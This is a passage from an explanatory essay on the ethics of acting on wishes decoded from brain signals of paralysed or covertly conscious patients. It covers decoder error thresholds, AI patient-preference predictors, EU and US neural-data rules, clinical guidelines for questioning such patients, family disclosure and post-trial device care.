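| Hold back without calling | below 20% | below 20% |

It is harder to justify an AI system acting alone when a nurse is available, especially if a mistake would be permanent. But the nurse may be busy or may also be wrong, and either would be a reason not to call.

One of the robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed shows how a system can use an involuntary signal as a reason to check with the person instead of as a final answer. A robot chose where to drill while a person watched. If it detected an error response, the person could correct its choice with a hand gesture, which it read from muscle activity. The robot ended up at the right target 97.3% of the time, probably mostly because of the gestures, since error detection averaged only about 54% in a test on two people.

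The rule has two limits. First, C and D should reflect what matters to Ruth, and a machine can't work them out from the same signals it is interpreting. She might hate being moved unexpectedly, in which case C is larger than D even for a pillow. Second, p is only the probability that she wants something. An operation also requires consent, so a machine would have no authority to go ahead even if p were 99.9%.

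### Predicting wishes from records and writings

Another kind of AI system would estimate what a patient wants without recording anything from their body. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that such a system is needed because most people never write an advance directive, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Surrogates are then supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, often under stress and with little time.

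In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how the predictor would use large surveys to relate people's treatment choices to characteristics such as age, religion and occupation, then estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what people of her age and religion tend to want.

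In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personalised version called the P4, which would be a language model further trained on material from the individual patient. They hope it would help surrogates who struggle to guess what the patient would want and who find it agonising to bear the responsibility alone.

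*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the P4 and recommends a different use of AI. If Ruth once wrote to a friend about ventilators, her family can read the letter, and a search tool could help them find it. But if she never mentioned the subject, a model would have to infer her view from messages about other things, and nobody could easily check the inference. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the P4, arguing that its critics' objections are not reasons to abandon it. The paper still describes the P4 as something to be built, so its accuracy is an open question.

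Researchers could test a predictor on people who can still speak by comparing its predictions with their answers. But success would show only that it works for people like them. The predictor's evidence about Ruth would come from before her stroke, so it would have the same weakness as Irene's directive. If living with paralysis had changed what Ruth wanted, her old messages wouldn't reveal it.

A brain signal is weaker evidence in some ways, but it is current. A predictor could reasonably supply the starting probability and the decoder could then update it, as long as staff can see both. Suppose a predictor gives a 95% chance that Ruth would like a single room, and her decoder then reports a no. Combining them gives an 89% chance that she would like one. If the screen shows only "89% likely to want a single room", staff won't know that she may just have refused one.

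### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, it classes emotion recognition as high-risk. Its definition of emotion recognition covers inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which probably includes brain recordings. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so a system that infers sadness could be covered when one that infers pain is not.

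Either system could still be high-risk if it were part of a medical device that needs outside approval. The manufacturer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, state its accuracy and design it so that a person can override or stop it. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

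The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats health data as sensitive and restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GDPR is not specific enough to govern what companies infer from brain data. The paper also calls for interfaces to show users how uncertain a decoded result is, because carers may otherwise act on a decoding error.

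UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and to require informed consent. It covers neural data and other bodily data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements.

Some binding laws protect neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Colorado generally requires consent to process neural data, but its law covers only data used to identify someone. California lets people limit how businesses use their neural data, but its law excludes information inferred from non-neural sources.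 Both states exempt much of the medical information that federal privacy law covers, so these laws may add little protection for hospital patients.

These laws mostly govern who may collect brain data and how they may use it. None sets a minimum probability for acting on a decoded wish, so the manufacturer of Ruth's robot arm could choose a 51% threshold for everything from her pillow to her medication, unless a regulator or the nursing home objected.

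## Safeguards from clinical ethics

Professional guidelines cover some of what these laws leave out. Doctors wrote the main ones to improve the diagnosis of people who seem unconscious, so they cover how to examine Victor but not how to find out whether he wants an operation. Other safeguards come from mistakes researchers have made when trying to get answers from such patients.

Suppose Victor's doctors decide that two noes are too few and plan a proper round of questions about his hand.

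### Before the first question

Examiners should first address anything that might stop the patient from concentrating. The Royal College of Physicians' British guideline, *Prolonged disorders of consciousness following sudden onset brain injury* (2020), advises them to look for pain and treat it, postpone the examination if the patient has a passing infection, allow rests, and choose the time when the patient is most alert. It also asks doctors to cut unnecessary drugs that reduce arousal, including sedatives, opiate painkillers and drugs for seizures or muscle spasms. The American Academy of Neurology's *Practice guideline update recommendations summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018) gives similar advice and adds that doctors should always assess and treat pain.

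These aims can conflict, because an opiate may relieve the pain that distracts Victor but also put him to sleep. *Disorders of consciousness diagnosis, interventions, and prognostication for the intensivist*, the report of a 2025 roundtable, warns that painkillers and sedatives can hide a patient's level of consciousness. If a sedative is essential, the Royal College of Physicians recommends examining the patient shortly before the next dose. But pain is likely to be worst shortly before the next dose of a painkiller. Staff may have to ask Victor a few questions with known answers at different times of day to see when he does best, which could take several days.

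Two other checks take only minutes. Kondziella, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma*, tell examiners to lift a patient's closed eyelids and ask for eye movements both up and down and from side to side. In their experience, doctors sometimes miss locked-in syndrome because they forget to do this. They also recommend holding up a mirror. Examiners were about one and a half times as likely to see a patient's eyes follow a mirror as to see them follow other things, such as pictures of faces. If Victor turned out to have some eye control, he might not need a scanner.

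A patient who can't hear a question will seem unable to answer it. If a patient doesn't startle at a loud noise, the Royal College of Physicians suggests recording the brain's electrical response to sounds to check whether they reach the brain. The test requires specialist equipment and doesn't show whether the patient understands words. Brain injury can also cause aphasia, a loss of language, and an aware patient with aphasia may get simple yes-or-no questions wrong. The College's guideline therefore also accepts non-verbal evidence that a patient has emerged from the minimally conscious state, such as choosing the correct picture from a pair six times out of six on two occasions. Victor's 19 correct answers already show that he can hear and understand short questions.

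The team should also write down in advance how many questions it will ask and what score counts as a pass. Otherwise it could keep asking until the results looked right, or run many analyses and pick the best. Picking the best analysis inflated the accuracies in the 48-question EEG study. The Royal College of Physicians has a fixed rule for patients who give yes-or-no responses at the bedside. They must answer all six questions correctly on two consecutive evaluations, and yes must be the right answer to half of the questions. Someone guessing would pass once in 4,096 attempts on average.

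Decoder errors make this strict rule unworkable for Victor and Ruth. A patient who knew every answer would pass only 54% of the time with a decoder that was right 95% of the time, and only 1.4% of the time with Ruth's decoder. A pass mark of 31 out of 48 would be fairer. A guesser would still fail more than 95% of the time, and Ruth would pass about 84% of the time if she knew every answer. But each question takes five minutes in Victor's scanner, so 48 questions would take four hours.

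### Asking about the operation

The guidelines say much less about how to ask someone what they want, so most of the next steps come from known errors.

As with Ruth, asking known-answer questions before, between and after the questions about the operation would show whether the decoder had drifted. The extra questions are a burden for a tired patient. If Victor can manage ten answers in a day, he may have to use six of them on facts everyone already knows.

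The person who interprets the signal should not know which question the patient was asked. A researcher who has to decide whether an unclear scan counts as a yes could steer the answer without noticing, as the helpers in facilitated communication did. One person can ask the questions from a shuffled list while another sees only the scan and a label such as "question 7". When doctors try a drug on a patient, the Royal College of Physicians similarly prefers observers who don't know when the treatment starts and stops. For Victor, blinding would require an extra member of staff, and nobody could follow up an interesting answer straight away.

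The doctors should ask each question in two opposite forms, as Birbaumer's team did, in case the decoder gives the same answer every time. They would alternate "Do you want the operation?" with "Do you want to leave your hand as it is?" This doubles the number of questions and may confuse a patient who has trouble with language.

If a scan shows no clear activity, the team should record "no answer". Kondziella and colleagues give a similar warning about diagnosis: failing to follow commands does not prove that a patient is unconscious. Recording "no answer" will leave gaps in the record, which may frustrate a family that has waited months for a reply.

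The team should repeat the questions on other days. Kondziella and colleagues say doctors should never classify a patient's consciousness from a single examination. In the study they rely on, using five examinations instead of one reduced wrong diagnoses from 36% to 5%. Those figures are about consciousness, but drowsiness can just as easily make an answer about surgery unreliable. Five sessions could, however, mean five ambulance journeys for Victor.

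A second kind of signal would help too. If Victor also answered no through EEG, or by doing mental arithmetic to widen his pupils, a fault in the scanner's decoder would be an unlikely explanation, though he could still have misunderstood the question both times. Many patients who can use one method can't use another, so getting no answer from the second method shouldn't invalidate the first answer.

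### Capacity, family and the right to stop

If the answers are consistent, a clinician with no stake in the device should judge whether Victor can make this decision, since even honest researchers can be too generous in judging their own system. *Ethics Along the Continuum of Research Involving Persons with Disorders of Consciousness* (Lewis, Young and colleagues, 2023) recommends restricting the role of researchers who have conflicts of interest and checking regularly during a study whether a participant has regained the ability to decide. Few clinicians are likely to understand both capacity and decoders, so an independent assessment may take a long time to arrange.

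Until someone establishes that Victor has capacity, a surrogate needs to be involved. In *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness*, Young, Bodien and Edlow (2022) point out that a surrogate may be under severe stress or may not know what the patient would want. They also quote the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, under which a person who can't consent should take part in the authorisation "as far as possible".

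Victor's sister can suggest questions and explain what he used to care about. But she shouldn't judge which of his answers are correct, or the team will repeat the mistake in the study by Liu and colleagues. She may feel shut out by this. She might also be the first to notice a real fault, so if she doubts an answer, the team can run more known-answer questions.

Victor also needs a way to stop. The Oviedo Convention lets research participants withdraw their consent at any time, but he can communicate only while the scanner is running and someone is asking him questions. The team should therefore ask him "Do you want to stop for today?" in each session and set a date for asking about the operation again. Decoder errors will sometimes end a session he wanted to continue.

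### Three guidelines and a positive scan

The British, American and European guidelines all recommend that doctors deal with problems such as sedation first and repeat a structured bedside examination. Their recommendations differ on brain tests like Victor's.

The Royal College of Physicians restricts these tests to registered research. It also says they are not a "practicable step" that the Mental Capacity Act requires doctors to take to help a patient decide. This reading of the Act doesn't bind the courts, but British hospitals are likely to follow it. Giacino and colleagues found too little evidence to support or oppose routine use. Kondziella and colleagues suggest considering the tests, where feasible, for any patient who doesn't follow commands at the bedside.

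The European guideline also says that when results conflict, doctors should classify the patient by the highest level of consciousness shown by the bedside examination, EEG or brain imaging. By that rule Victor is conscious, even if every bedside examination suggests otherwise. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Ethical Implications of Neuroimaging That Detects Covert Consciousness* points out that this makes a diagnosis incomplete without fMRI or EEG tests, and only a few centres can provide the advanced forms of these tests. It adds that neither the American nor the European guideline explains when or how to use the results in decisions.

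The European rule finds more conscious patients but produces more false alarms. Suppose two tests each detect 40% of conscious patients and wrongly flag 5% of unconscious ones, and their errors are independent. If one positive result is enough, doctors find 64 of every 100 conscious patients and wrongly flag about ten of every 100 unconscious ones. If both tests must be positive, doctors find 16 of every 100 conscious patients and wrongly flag one in 400 unconscious ones.

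For everyday care, one positive result should be enough. If the staff are wrong about Victor, they will have talked to someone who couldn't hear them and treated pain he didn't feel. The choice is harder when a family is deciding about life support, because a false positive could keep an unconscious patient alive for years against his earlier wishes.

The rule also can't settle a disagreement between two answers. If EEG decodes a yes to surgery and the scanner decodes a no, neither is the "higher" result. The team should record the question as unresolved and look for the reason they differ.

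The Royal College of Physicians is cautious about brain imaging because about one in five healthy volunteers produce no detectable activity when they imagine a movement, many patients can't lie flat for an hour, and the clinical meaning of the results is still unclear. The first reason is a good one for distrusting a negative scan, but Victor's scan was positive. In *Prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2021), Owen and two coauthors, a neurologist and a lawyer-ethicist, questioned the guideline's rejection of brain imaging. Owen led the original tennis experiment, so he has an interest in the method, but the objection is serious.

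The college's stronger argument for refusing to relax its six-out-of-six rule is that a patient who officially emerges from the minimally conscious state may no longer qualify for specialist services. A vulnerable person could therefore lose some of their care because of a more optimistic diagnosis.

These positions had changed little by late 2026. The American Academy of Neurology reaffirmed its *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations* (2018) in July 2024, so they remain in force. The Royal College planned to review its guideline in 2025, but NR Times' *Two journeys, one team*, an article on British rehabilitation, still treats the 2020 edition as part of the main national framework. No newer European version seems to have appeared.

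### People the safeguards could silence

Bodien and colleagues found cognitive motor dissociation in 60 patients. Under the British guideline, patients like these would get a brain test only if a research team recruited them.

The procedure proposed for Victor could also keep people from being heard. A woman who tires after six answers can't finish a 48-question test, however clearly she knows what she wants. If the staff then disregard her answers, they still have to decide when to turn her, what to give her for pain and whether to leave the television on. They will sometimes decide wrongly, and nobody will count those mistakes as errors of the procedure.

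The best reply is that the requirements should rise with the stakes, following the same reasoning as the cost-based rule for Ruth's robot arm. A hospital could adopt something like this:

| Decision | What staff need before acting on a yes |
|---|---|
| A pillow, music or television | One answer from a decoder that beats chance, followed by "Is that better?" |
| A splint | Matching answers to opposite questions, and a surrogate's agreement if capacity is in doubt |
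| Hand surgery | Consistent answers on several days and an independent capacity assessment |
| Stopping life support | The same evidence as for surgery, a second kind of signal if possible, and a review by someone outside the team |

The table is for a yes because even a weak no can be a good reason to postpone surgery.

A decoder must perform better than chance even when it is used only to choose music. Acting on a random yes would do little immediate harm, but a family that watched their mother "choose" a record every afternoon might come to trust the same decoder's answers about surgery.

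The bottom row is the hardest to justify. Someone who can speak can refuse a ventilator in one sentence, while a completely locked-in patient might need weeks of testing to do the same. If she has only one working signal, strictly requiring a second would take away her right to refuse. An outside reviewer could instead accept other evidence, such as a directive she wrote while she could still communicate with her eyes. But dropping the extra checks altogether would expose patients who want to live to irreversible decoder errors.

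### What to ask first

Lewis and colleagues note that participants with covert consciousness cannot choose when others communicate with them or what the communication is about, so the staff have to decide where to start.

Questions about comfort and daily choices are a good place to begin. Victor could benefit the same day, mistakes would do little harm, and staff could often check an answer by acting on it. If he says his neck hurts, a nurse can move his head and ask again. Seeing that his answers change something would also give him a reason to keep making the effort.

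But if the staff only ask about comfort, they may not discover that he wants to know what happened in the crash. They could end each session with "Is there something else you want to talk about?" and then offer a few topics, such as his body, his family, his treatment and the future, with "none of these" as a last option. This would use some of the few answers he can give, but it would give him a little control over the conversation.

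Asking Victor whether he wants to go on living is hard to defend if nobody is prepared to do anything about his answer. Suppose a research team records a no and leaves, because the law or the decoder's error rate prevents anyone from acting on it. If he meant it, he has told someone he wants to die and been left alone with that. If the decoder was wrong, his sister may still hear that he wants to die and believe it for years. With a decoder like Ruth's, three in ten patients who wanted to live would appear to say they didn't.

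However, staff can often act on the reason for a wish to die even when they can't act on the wish. Andrea's wish depended on a prognosis that nobody had given her. Another patient might have untreated pain, or believe that his care is ruining his family. If nobody asks about the reason, these problems may continue for years.

Asking the question can be defensible if the decoder has passed its test and the patient has agreed to discuss the subject. The staff should also tell him beforehand what they can and can't do, and someone should return the next day with further questions. A single research session is unlikely to meet these conditions.

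### Telling the family

Doctors also have to decide what to tell Victor's sister about a result they are unsure of. The Royal College of Physicians describes the decision of whether and how to disclose such findings as an ethical dilemma, and Massachusetts General Hospital lists how best to explain them as an open question.

Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers plan for sharing results with surrogates when they design the study, with advice from ethicists and the review board. Before the test, they should explain to surrogates what the results could mean for them and find out whether they want to know the results. They should also make sure that surrogates treat both positive and negative results with caution.

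Caution matters because families may be deciding about life support at the time. Giacino and colleagues cite a study of severe traumatic brain injury in which 70% of hospital deaths were associated with the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. Whether treatment was withdrawn depended more on the hospital than on patient characteristics such as age or how the pupils reacted. If local habits have that much influence, the way a doctor describes an ambiguous scan may also affect a family's decision.

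A family told that "the scan was negative" could easily take the result as final. It would be better for the doctor to say, "We found no sign that he can follow instructions, but this test misses many people who can." After a positive result, the doctor should explain that following an instruction doesn't show that the patient can make medical decisions or will recover. An honest explanation may leave the family more uncertain than before, and some relatives would rather not have the patient tested for that reason.

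Decoded wishes need different rules because if Victor's sister watches the first session on a screen, she may see a yes to surgery that the next four contradict. The team could agree with her in advance to wait until the planned questions are finished, then report his answers about the operation with the number of yeses, noes and missing answers. They should pass on a report of pain immediately, because a nurse can check on him at once.

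If Victor can answer, he may have views about who hears his answers. Before sharing anything personal, the team can ask him, "May we tell your sister?"

### When the trial ends

Someone who depends on a speech implant, as Casey Harrell does, could lose their voice when a study ends or a part fails. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) treats the loss of functions that participants depend on as a safety problem, alongside surgical complications. It proposes a system of safety checks that continues until the person stops using the implant, though researchers still have to test the system at several centres.

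According to *What happens after a neural implant study*, the United States has no uniform requirement to provide any services once such a study ends. Some former participants still get new batteries and software updates. Others have the implant removed or live with a deactivated one. *Posttrial responsibilities to participants in neural device research* reports that most patients who benefit from a device want to keep it, but that the support they need is inconsistent. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices* adds that participants may need surgery to remove the device, or medical care for problems caused by the research.

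Some follow-up care is easier to arrange before the trial starts. Monash Lens' *Experimental brain implants are on the rise* recommends asking participants' regular doctors during recruitment what follow-up care they could safely provide. Getting care from these doctors would reduce travel and make participants less dependent on the original research team, although some procedures would still require specialists.

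Ian Burkhart was paralysed from the chest down in a diving accident in 2010. For seven and a half years, he had an implant designed for hand control. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he regained movement in his arm and then lost it. Surgeons removed the implant in 2021 because of an infection where a cable entered his scalp.

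Burkhart later founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group led by people who have taken part in implant trials. Its recommendations, *OUR BCI*, were published on 10 November 2026 and cover 13 areas. *OUR BCI* calls for prospective participants to get contact details for peer groups and help judging a trial's quality, including its plans for after it ends. It also says that healthcare professionals shouldn't withhold information about trials, and that sharing this information doesn't amount to recommending that someone take part.

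Newsroom America reports that the group wants researchers to maintain devices for a reasonable period after a trial, give participants plenty of time to prepare for removal surgery, and set aside money to support them through it. Participants should be able to see their own brain data whenever they want and share it with their doctors, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements.

The recommendations are voluntary, though the BCI Pioneers Coalition hopes they will lead to a binding code of practice. Some are vague. For example, a "reasonable period" could mean six months to a sponsor and ten years to someone who speaks through the device. The group was also small and worked through Zoom discussions, which are much easier for people who can talk. Jennifer Chandler, a law professor who helped write the document, calls it version one.

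Someone who can communicate only through an implant needs an additional protection because, once the device fails, she can't object to its removal or correct anything she said through it. While it still works, researchers could ask her whether she would want surgeons to remove the implant if it fails, who should speak for her afterwards, and which of her recorded wishes staff should still follow a year later.
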